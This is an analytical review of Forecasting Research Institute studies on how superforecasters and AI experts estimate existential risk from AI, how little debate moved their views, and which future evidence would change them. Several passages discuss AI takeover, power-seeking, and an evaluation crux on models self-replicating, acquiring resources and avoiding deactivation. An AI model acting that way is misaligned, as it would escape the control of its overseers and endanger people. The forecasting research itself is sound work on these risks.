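The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that "neither side materially moved the other's views", perhaps because participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed.

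The answers within each group did move on some questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* covers two questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do whatever people can. The first was when an AI system would have a long list of abilities, and the second was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates, measured by standard deviation, fell by 38% on the first question and 42% on the second. Among the AI experts, it rose by 35% and 207%.

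A few extreme answers can have a large effect on a standard deviation, so these results may not mean that discussion brought the superforecasters together and drove the experts apart. In a group of 30 people whose dates have a standard deviation of 20 years, one person switching to a date about 320 years later than the others' average would triple the standard deviation. The answers about AI risk also included extremes. In the first stage, one superforecaster gave a 21.9% chance of extinction by 2030, while the group's final median was one in a million.

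Karger says FRI collected too few early answers to measure convergence on the shorter-range questions, which he calls a flaw. Some participants first answered those questions later in the tournament, so they had no earlier forecast to compare.

FRI also asked participants before and after the tournament how they would divide money and researchers' time among the risks. One question was how to divide $50 billion if the world were spending nothing on prevention. The superforecasters gave the largest share to AI before the tournament and to nuclear weapons afterwards. They still put AI first when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, as did the experts. The change on the $50 billion question suggests that some superforecasters reconsidered, though it could reflect a small shift in the shares or a difference in who answered the second survey.

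The two groups also remained far apart on nuclear war. The nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio was almost the same for AI, but the gap in percentage points was more than five times as large. Both groups put the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. They had a long record of past events for estimating that risk, but not for estimating the risk of extinction from AI or nuclear war.

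FRI asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only once, in a survey after the tournament, because its funders worried that debating these risks would spread dangerous information. The tournament therefore can't show whether discussion changed those estimates. In the survey, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 0.01%, far below their figure for AI.

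### Tired participants and new arguments

Estimates may have moved little because people stopped trying. McCluskey found the first round of persuasion moderately productive, but he thought there was little more to gain from discussion after a couple of weeks, and the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. Another participant said that superforecasters and experts met only after months of work, when enthusiasm had faded and FRI no longer required people to post on the forum. Others disagreed, and one thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

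In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Feedback often arrived more than a week later, after the participant had forgotten the details. Other people's notes seemed hasty, and the team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. The participant would have preferred teams of three to five. Another participant had never changed their mind in a comment thread and wanted to set up calls instead.

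Experts were also much more likely to drop out than superforecasters. A reader of the report put the rates at 51% and 19%. Yet the final medians for AI catastrophe include forecasts from 30 of the 32 AI experts. If AI experts dropped out at a similar rate to the other experts, some of those forecasts must come from people who had left and could no longer revise them. This would make the AI experts look less willing to change their minds than they were.

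FRI found that few of even the most active participants changed their minds, which partly answers the complaint about effort. If the arguments were persuasive but too few people read them, the most active participants should have changed their views the most. However, they used the same slow threads and divided their attention among the same long list of questions, so their stability can't show what a better conversation would have done.

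People new to the arguments about AI may also have needed more than a few months to absorb them while considering dozens of other questions. McCluskey says that many superforecasters saw the latest progress as more of the hype that had led to disappointment before, and he never got them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also had much less evidence to show them in 2022 than he would have had a year later.

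McCluskey's main success was with someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI system could ever understand causality. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the person had other doubts that never came up. The argument worked because the sceptic had named a specific obstacle that McCluskey could address. It is much harder to answer someone whose doubt is a general sense that AI is overhyped.

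Small movements are hard to judge in groups of this size. With only about 30 AI experts, a few people changing their answers could shift the median noticeably, so readers need to know how much of any change could be chance. Two evaluators who reviewed the report for The Unjournal (2024), which publishes evaluations of research, asked for more statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal later compared the report with the journal version, with help from an AI model, and concluded that FRI had not adopted this suggestion.

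### The survey after the tournament, and a second look in 2023

In the months after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070 and to estimate the risk of extinction again. The median among the 78 superforecasters who answered was 1%, more than four times their median of 0.225% in the tournament. Some accounts compare the 1% with the 0.38% in the main results, but that figure includes people who did not answer the later survey.

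| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | 2.20 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.0 | 1.84 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 0.89 |

If we suppose that AGI arrives by 2070, the gap between the groups shrinks by only about a sixth in log-odds, so doubts about whether AGI will come in time can't be the main reason for the superforecasters' low estimates. Extending the forecast by another hundred years narrows the gap more, bringing the groups' estimates within a factor of about two of each other. Many superforecasters seem to have thought that AGI could be dangerous but that a disaster would take longer.

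The superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070. FRI defined AGI for this survey as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a similar degree. Multiplying 13% by 1% gives 0.13%, a little over half of their overall 0.225%. The rest would have to come from cases where AGI arrives after 2070 or less capable AI causes the disaster, although medians do not have to add up this way.

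These are answers to a hypothetical question, so they do not show that anyone had become more worried. Participants gave them in a survey without another round of discussion, so they are closer to one-shot answers than to deliberated ones. FRI also gave a detailed definition of extinction in the tournament but not in the survey. Only 23 AI experts answered the conditional questions.

In May 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, FRI asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most did not. Good Judgment's superforecasters raised their overall estimate for Carlsmith's scenario that month, but the group had also held a discussion and added some new members.

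Few people answered the follow-up, and there is no record of whether each had expected something like GPT-4, so readers can't tell from their answers whether an estimate was considered or entrenched.

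## What happened when the two camps worked through each other's arguments?

After the XPT, critics such as the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that few participants had changed their minds because they had spent too little time on AI. FRI tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree state each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the two camps still disagreed widely after eight weeks of work on AI alone.

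### Who took part and what they did

FRI drew the sceptical group from XPT participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It picked eleven whose reasoning and cooperative manner had impressed the organisers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI wanted eleven people who would probably put the risk above 10% and could explain why. It asked for names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI.

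This partly answers McCluskey's doubt that the XPT's experts knew enough about AI. But neither group represents AI researchers or forecasters in general, because FRI chose people who disagreed strongly. FRI also chose cooperative people who explained themselves well, which should have made persuasion easier than it would be between typical members of the two camps.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The XPT's extinction question did not include such a collapse, so the two projects' forecasts are not strictly comparable.

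The groups' names fit some members loosely. One concerned participant started at 4% and one sceptic at 3%. Many sceptics also considered themselves worried about AI, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Before the debate, the sceptics read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the British government's research agency ARIA. FRI did less to teach the concerned group the sceptics' arguments.

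Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which were mostly events that could happen by 2030 and would change their forecasts.

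FRI asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both figures are high for a single subject, but the average participant spent only three or four hours talking to an opponent, because FRI moderated only about 35 one-hour calls and few others took place. The project therefore included less live argument than the total hours suggest, which matters if live argument changes minds.

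### How far the forecasts moved

Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project, and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs, four lowered them and one made no change. The remaining sceptic's forecast also went up, but only because it had contained a typing mistake.

| | Concerned group | Sceptical group | Gap in percentage points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
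|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% | 24.9 | 250 | 5.81 |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 | 5.34 |
| Mean at the start | 28.4% | 0.54% | 27.9 | 53 | 4.29 |
| Mean at the end | 23.8% | 0.46% | 23.3 | 52 | 4.21 |

Measured in percentage points, the gap between the medians shrank by about 20%, nearly all of it because the concerned group's median fell by 5 points, while the sceptics' rose by 0.02. Measured in log-odds, the gap shrank by only about 8%. A government that had been relying on the concerned group's estimate would now have somewhat less reason to spend money on prevention, while one relying on the sceptics' estimate would hardly change its plans.

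The sceptics' share of the movement is larger in log-odds, which measure how much evidence it would take to justify each change, than in percentage points. The concerned group's drop from 25% to 20% took the odds of catastrophe from 1:3 to 1:4, a cut of a quarter. The sceptics' rise from 0.10% to 0.12% increased the odds by a fifth. By this measure, the concerned group accounted for about 60% of the total movement and the sceptics for about 40%.

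Even so, both changes were tiny compared with the distance between the groups. Raising the sceptics' final median to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not.

The means suggest even less convergence. The gap between them fell by 16% in percentage points but by only about 2% in log-odds, because both groups' means went down and the ratio between them hardly changed. Judged by the means, both camps became a little less worried and neither came much closer to the other's view. (The individual forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues list for the end of the project give the concerned group a mean of 23.4%, slightly below the 23.8% they report, but the conclusion is the same with either figure.)

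The sceptics' mean fell while their median rose because a mean depends heavily on the largest numbers. The two most worried sceptics went from 3% to 2% and from 1.5% to 1%. These drops outweighed all the increases among the other sceptics, including one from 0.4% to 1.1%. The median depends only on the person in the middle, who went from 0.10% to 0.12%.

With eleven people in each group, a single participant can decide whether a median moves. The sceptics' median would have stayed at 0.10% if one sceptic had not gone from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's median would have stayed at 25% if one person had not dropped from 25% to 20%. The reasons these people gave are therefore better evidence of persuasion than the medians are.

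### The reasons people gave

The participant whose revised estimate moved the concerned group's median credited the public response to AI risk rather than the sceptics. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project started, and during the following weeks regulators and the public began to pay more attention to AI. The participant wrote that the seriousness with which relevant people were taking the risk "has exceeded my (fairly high) expectations". The participant had already expected some reaction and made a modest adjustment when the actual reaction was stronger, which is how a considered estimate, in the sense used earlier, should change.

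Two others also mentioned the prospect of a stronger response from society. One halved their forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because a shift in public opinion had made governments and companies more likely to slow the development of more capable AI. That revision accounts for more than half of the total fall in the concerned group's forecasts. The other went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had been missing from their original reasoning.

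Rosenberg and colleagues attribute all three changes to policy responses. The last is less clear-cut, because the sceptics had argued throughout the project that people would react to danger, and the debate may have drawn this participant's attention to the omission. FRI had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without debating, so separating the effect of events from the effect of arguments depends mostly on participants' own explanations, which are not always right.

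The other three concerned participants who lowered their forecasts had different reasons or gave none. One dropped from 65% to 55% after the forum discussions and short forecasting exercises made them think it more likely that AI would take over without killing everyone straight away. They put the chance of such a takeover at 10%, and they had lowered their forecast of catastrophe by the same 10 percentage points, so they had not become much more optimistic about the future. Another went from 22.9% to 17.5% because our species' record of driving other human species to extinction turned out to be less bleak than they had thought. The last went from 4% to 2.4% without saying why.

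The largest rise among the sceptics, in percentage points, was from 0.4% to 1.1%. This participant had begun to worry about a period when AI systems were gaining control over people but were not yet clearly superior, and the two might come into conflict as rising and established powers sometimes do. They also thought it more likely than before that an AI system would have no connection with human beings at all. The median sceptic, whose estimate rose much less, gave similar reasons, including that AI might become so useful that people would rely on it where a failure could do great harm.

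One sceptic did say that another person had changed their mind. This participant discussed instrumental convergence with someone whose name FRI removed, learned that somebody they knew of was more worried than they had assumed, and then raised their estimate of that risk. But they kept thinking after the project formally ended, and came to expect that regulation would hold back open-source AI and slow the technology down. Their final forecast was 2%, one percentage point lower than their initial forecast.

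Many of the sceptics' other changes had little to do with the case for AI risk:

- One doubled their forecast to 0.2%, partly because they had reread the definition and noticed that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died much later.
- One halved theirs to 0.1%. Working through Carlsmith's premises had given them a figure about a hundred times lower, and they admitted that they had been "hedging up".
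- One doubled a forecast simply because most other people's were higher, having earlier cut it without explanation. They finished at 0.02%, a fifth of their original figure.
- One lowered theirs from 1.5% to 1% to match their own calculations on another question.

One sceptic began with a forecast of one in a hundred million. On a call, they said there was perhaps an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that if it did change, it would almost certainly go up. They then realised that their current forecast was too low. A consistent forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so anyone who expects their estimate to rise should raise it now. The sceptic multiplied the forecast by ten, and later by ten again, the second time with "very little in the way of logic".

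These explanations suggest that some of the sceptics' exact numbers were offhand even after weeks of work. These sceptics had clearly thought about whether AI would wipe out humanity and were sure it was very unlikely. But they had no firm basis for choosing between one in a million and one in a hundred million, and could switch between such figures without changing their view of AI. Such changes look large in log-odds, which is a weakness of that measure when forecasts are close to zero.

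Excluding the typing mistake, half the participants ended closer to the other camp than they started. They do not look unusually stubborn compared with participants in other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% said it had led them or their adversary to shift beliefs, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run studies together and could learn from the results, whereas FRI's participants were arguing about future events.

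### Could each camp state the other's case?

If the XPT had failed because people misunderstood one another, participants who had learned to explain the opposing view should have converged. At the end of the project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers by theme and compared the arguments each camp gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view.

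| Argument a camp gave for its own view | Did its opponents' summary include it? |
|---|---|
| **Sceptical group** | |
| Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| Theory should not count for too much without real examples | Yes |
| People will probably manage to align and control AI | Yes, in similar terms |
| There is little evidence that AI will want to harm large numbers of people | No |
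| 2100 is too soon | No |
| **Concerned group** | |
| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to something so new | Yes |
| Progress is fast | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Yes |
| Alignment is a hard technical problem | Yes |
| Competition may make developers careless | Yes |

The match is good, and some of the gaps come from how Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the answers. For example, two concerned participants did mention how long it takes to integrate AI into the economy, which is part of the sceptics' case that 2100 is too soon. At least one sceptic seems to have fully imagined the other side's point of view, complaining on its behalf about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" towards instrumental convergence.

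The missing argument about survival is more interesting. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post announcing the results pointed out that this argument came first in the concerned group's list and was absent from the sceptics' version. Soares had used the same argument against Carlsmith's method of multiplying premises. Someone who has not taken it in may believe the other camp is just assigning higher probabilities to the same chain of events, when some of its members begin by expecting disaster and ask what might prevent it. But the omission may not mean much, because Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who gave this argument in the final survey, although others had made it during the project.

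Listing an opponent's arguments is also a fairly easy test. FRI's researchers judged the match themselves and did not ask participants whether the other camp had understood them. In a harder test, members of each camp would have tried to pick out their own side's summaries from a mix of genuine and imitation ones.

FRI asked participants what they thought of the other group. Seven sceptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the sceptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. These ratings reflect whether people got on more than whether they understood each other, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood their arguments or got its facts wrong.

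Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach than the ability to summarise an argument. Early in the report they call the project "moderate evidence" against the idea that poor engagement or misunderstanding explains the disagreement, but in the conclusion they call it "strong evidence". "Moderate" fits better. The sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, so it is hard to believe that they had never heard the case for AI risk, but another year, or more time in the same room, might have had a greater effect.

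The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration", where the original had "the potential and pitfalls", so this version puts more weight on what the method failed to do. The evidence still came from a project of 22 people with no control group.

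### Where the two camps agreed

After a participant suggested asking about a wider range of futures, FRI surveyed both camps and found that they expected very capable AI this century. The survey defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics' median implied a 90% chance of such AI by 2100, and the concerned group's implied 88%, so the sceptics were not relying on AI progress coming to a halt.

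The groups also came closer together when the question covered less extreme disasters or a longer period. FRI asked about six bad outcomes. In three of them, AI causes extinction because people use it for that purpose, because the AI intends it, or by accident. In a fourth, AI helps reduce the population to less than half its 2023 level. In the other two, most people survive but life is miserable, either because some people use AI to harm others or because of AI itself. FRI counted life as miserable if life satisfaction in the median country was below 4 out of 10. At the time, the median country was Bolivia, with 5.7.

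| What AI causes | By | Concerned group | Sceptical group | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe (final forecasts) | 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 5.34 |
| Deaths of over 60% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 32% | 1% | 3.84 |
| At least one of the six bad outcomes | 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 1.88 |
| At least one of the six bad outcomes | 3023 | 40% | 30% | 0.44 |

Most of the narrowing comes from the broader definition of a bad outcome. Broadening the question from existential catastrophe to any of the six outcomes, while keeping the 2100 deadline, removes about two thirds of the original gap in log-odds. Extending the deadline by more than nine centuries then removes most of the rest. FRI did not ask about extinction alone over a thousand years, so we can't tell how much the longer period by itself would have narrowed the gap. It would probably have narrowed it somewhat,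 because the XPT participants' forecasts of extinction had also drawn closer when FRI moved the deadline from 2100 to 2200.

The second row of the table differs from the XPT, where the AI experts and the superforecasters had similar views of how often an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. In the 2023 project, the sceptics' forecast of existential catastrophe was only about an eighth of their forecast for the deaths of 60% of humanity, whereas the concerned group's was nearly two thirds. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the XPT counted the deaths of 10% of humanity as a catastrophe. But the 2023 forecasts fit the sceptics' argument that some people would survive almost anything.

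The two groups differed on when a bad outcome was most likely. The concerned group put the chance at 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the eight centuries after that. The sceptics' figures for the same periods were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. These add up to about 40%, the same as the concerned group's total. The table gives 30% for the sceptics because their median for no bad outcome in a thousand years was 70%, and medians of separate questions need not add up. The groups also agreed less closely than they appear to, since that 70% was higher than at least three quarters of the concerned group's answers.

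Although the two groups agreed on the total, they disagreed about what made it up. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that powerful AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, against the sceptics' 0.02%. The sceptics thought it slightly more likely that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a worldwide surveillance state, at 4% against 2%. The concerned group was also more optimistic about good outcomes, giving a 38% chance that powerful AI would arrive and life satisfaction would exceed 8 out of 10, against the sceptics' 13.5%. The concerned group expected AI to change the world enormously by 2100, for better or worse, while the sceptics gave more weight to futures in which life went on much as before or people chose not to use powerful AI widely.

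Participants answered these questions in a survey, and there are no earlier answers to compare them with. The debate may have brought the two groups together on the long-term risk, or they may have agreed about it from the start.

The last question was when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three sceptics said it would never happen, and some participants did not think the change would necessarily be bad.

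The sceptics therefore expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100 but to take about another 350 years to displace them. Rosenberg and colleagues called three of them to ask why, read the group's written reasons, and found several explanations. Some important tasks might still need people, much as the last few difficulties have held up self-driving cars. AI might be slow to acquire the physical skills needed to control real-world resources, or might run short of useful training data. Some sceptics thought that people and AI might gradually merge, so there would be no date when one displaced the other.

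## Which future evidence do the two camps say would move them?

Eight weeks of argument changed few minds in the 2023 collaboration, but people who reject each other's arguments may still respond to the same events. FRI therefore asked participants what evidence by 2030 would change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

### Turning an answer into numbers

Participants and FRI's researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, FRI picked about eleven promising ones, turned them into forecasting questions and asked everyone to spend roughly ten minutes on each. This produced 33 quick forecasts. FRI then developed the best ideas into four longer questions that took about an hour each.

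For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen. They used the rule that today's estimate should equal the average of the possible later ones. If C is the crux event and U is the catastrophe:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

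A large change of mind matters little to this exercise if the forecaster thinks the event that would cause it is almost impossible. FRI therefore ranked the questions by their *value of information*, which takes into account both the size of each possible change and its probability. The measure uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. If the new estimate *p* is right, moving to it from the old estimate *q* improves the expected score by:

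D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is the average improvement across the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

FRI also expresses each value as a percentage of the maximum possible, which is the value of a question whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples, one for each camp. The table adds the averages and the values of information, using base-10 logarithms.

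| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate today | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of the crux event | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Weighted average | 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25% | 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1% |
| Value of information | 0.013 | 0.0023 |
| Share of the maximum | 5% | 9.5% |

These examples are about as informative as the median participant's single best question. Picking each participant's best question tends to overstate how informative the questions are, because anyone who makes more than 30 rough guesses will probably make one that looks informative by chance. When FRI ranked the questions by their median value in each group, the best one resolving by 2030 reached only 2.4% of the maximum for the concerned group and 1.2% for the sceptics.

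A forecaster whose estimate is near zero cannot consistently expect it to change much. If someone at 0.1% saw more than a 10% chance of later being above 1%, their average future estimate would be above 0.1%, so they should raise their estimate now. Similarly, a sceptic at 0.12%, the group's final median, can see at most a 0.6% chance of ever reaching the concerned group's 20%. A concerned forecaster at 25%, however, could consistently see a 75% chance of ending up near zero. The sceptics' small expected changes therefore follow from their low estimates and don't show that they were stubborn.

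### The evaluation crux

FRI's most promising question for bringing the camps together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar project would conclude that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The median sceptic gave such a conclusion a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant 25%.

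FRI identified this question with a second measure, the *value of discrimination*, which is how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by adding up how much each person's expected score would rise if they adopted the other's estimate and the other were right. This sum equals the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log-odds. The value of discrimination is today's disagreement minus the average disagreement after the answer, so a negative value means the answer should increase their disagreement.

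The two people usually disagree about how likely the event is, so FRI combines their views by multiplying their odds and taking the square root. It did this for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The METR question, in its ten-minute or one-hour version, was the best crux for 49 pairs. The next most frequent, about an AI that writes and deploys better AI software without permission, was best for seven.

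Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

The concerned participant gave the finding a 31.5% chance and the sceptic gave it 15%, for a combined chance of about 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the expected gap falls about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.48 points. They seem to have calculated that percentage with their logarithmic measure and then applied it to the gap in points. Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives 21.7 points, a fall of one point rather than 1.2.

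Even this small convergence depends on the two participants disagreeing about the event's probability. The concerned participant puts it at 31.5%, and at that probability their estimate would not change on average. Their expected estimate falls only because FRI's calculation uses 22%, which makes the reassuring answer more likely than they think it is. If both participants had given the event the same probability, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 percentage points.

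Most of the expected convergence between the two groups also comes from a "no" outcome. The median concerned participant's estimate would then drop to about 22.8%, after years of progress without these abilities appearing. But FRI calculated that figure from the other two answers, and participants did not have to say directly how reassured they would be.

A "yes" would leave the concerned group's median at 25%, because its members disagreed about what it would mean. One would add ten percentage points because dangerous AI would be closer than expected. Others would worry less because evaluators would have caught the problem in time.

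A "yes" would move the median sceptic from 0.1% to 1%. The gap between that person and someone who stays at 25% would shrink by less than one percentage point, from 24.9 to 24. In log-odds, however, it would shrink by 40%, from 5.81 to 3.50, whereas eight weeks of debate shrank the gap between the medians by only 8%. A "yes" would therefore persuade sceptics far more than the debate did, but they would still be far less worried than the concerned group.

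The sceptics expected to learn little from this question mainly because they thought a "yes" was very unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how informative the question would be for sceptics if the concerned group's probability of a "yes" was correct. The question then rose from eighth to second on the sceptics' list, and its median value was about 120 times as high.

One sceptic explained in advance why a "yes" might not worry them. The models might barely have the three abilities, never use them outside a test, harm nobody, or be unable to improve themselves. The sceptic also thought the finding would probably lead people to work harder on safeguards.

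### Alignment research and demonstrated harm

The next table gives the median answers on several other cruxes. For comparison, the groups' starting medians were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: estimate if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
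| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The XPT superforecasters' median reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| An AI system, acting on its own, changes or heavily influences an election result | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |
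| AI causes a major disaster and then a larger one | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |

The concerned group would respond most to news about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A theoretical solution would reduce its median estimate to 2%, but would not change the median sceptic's estimate. The sceptics would respond more to evidence that AI was causing harm or seeking power. They had argued that killing everyone is hard, so it makes sense that a technology capable of doing so would also worry them.

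Some popular topics were surprisingly weak cruxes. Six questions had no value of information for the median person in either group:

- whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year
- whether AI would write published review articles and top-ten phone apps
- whether the American government would require testing before deployment
- whether AI would divide Democrats and Republicans
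- whether researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of instrumental convergence
- whether experts in fields such as evolutionary biology and neuroscience would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents pursue goals such as self-preservation

The wording may explain some of these results. One concerned participant thought instrumental convergence was easy to demonstrate, and another said everything depended on who judged the demonstrations. Both groups considered the underlying idea important, and related questions about power-seeking AI did better.

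Much faster economic growth would change most participants' estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but in different directions. FRI asked whether world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The sceptics all put the chance at 11.2% or lower, and the concerned participants all put it at 15% or higher. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would be more worried about catastrophe, eight would be less worried and four would not change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

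Participants mostly treated these events as clues about the kind of world they would be in. Someone who says new AI regulation would make them more worried may think the regulation is useful but expect governments to pass it only after something alarming has happened. A government therefore can't use these answers to work out which policies would reduce the risk.

### Waiting for other people to change their minds

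For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. These people were alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not change their estimates and two would become less worried. One sceptic explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

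FRI expected this question to widen the disagreement because the alignment researchers would probably not halve their estimates. That result would make the concerned participants more worried, while most sceptics would not change their estimates. For the middle pair, FRI's measure of disagreement would rise by about 10%.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly treat a change of mind among their peers as a sign of new evidence, rather than follow it out of loyalty. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open what that evidence would be. Most of the sceptics were XPT superforecasters themselves, so FRI was partly asking them whether they would change their minds if people like them did.

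### Ten minutes and an hour

Some of these answers changed a lot when participants had longer to think. FRI asked twice about AI causing two increasingly serious disasters, adding some clarifications the second time. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe after such disasters was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version, so the same events made the median participant more worried in the first version but less worried in the second. The sceptics' median rose from 0.32% to 1.3%.

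Their policy forecasts changed too. In the ten-minute version, the median sceptic gave a 15% chance that at least four of twelve proposed American AI policies would be in place by 2030. In the one-hour version, FRI asked about at least five policies, which should be less likely, but the sceptics' median rose to 50%. The concerned group's median fell from 65% to 36%. Different people may have answered each time, but changes this large suggest that many of the quick answers were offhand.

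FRI tested how much its question rankings depended on which eleven people were in each group. Among the questions resolving by 2030, the concerned group's first choice was about alignment researchers, and it stayed near the top in almost every simulated group. The sceptics' first choice ranked above any given alternative about three quarters of the time, but much of the rest of their ranking was noise.

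### Looking for better cruxes

FRI also looked for cruxes by individually interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then usually described a path of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates. Interviewers looked for signs that were at least 10% likely, sometimes assuming that an earlier sign had already appeared.

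FRI's staff turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions and gave them to eight superforecasters. They then compared 13 of the questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The popular questions from forecasting websites were fairly easy to beat, because people there choose questions that interest them, not necessarily those most informative about extinction. Even the best interview question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths by 2050 and society failing to respond effectively, provided only 6.3% of the maximum information, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

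The second-best interview question was whether AI systems would take important rights or freedoms away from many people in a country by 2030. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Both the superforecasters and the experts found questions about such harms informative, but the experts were more interested in alignment.

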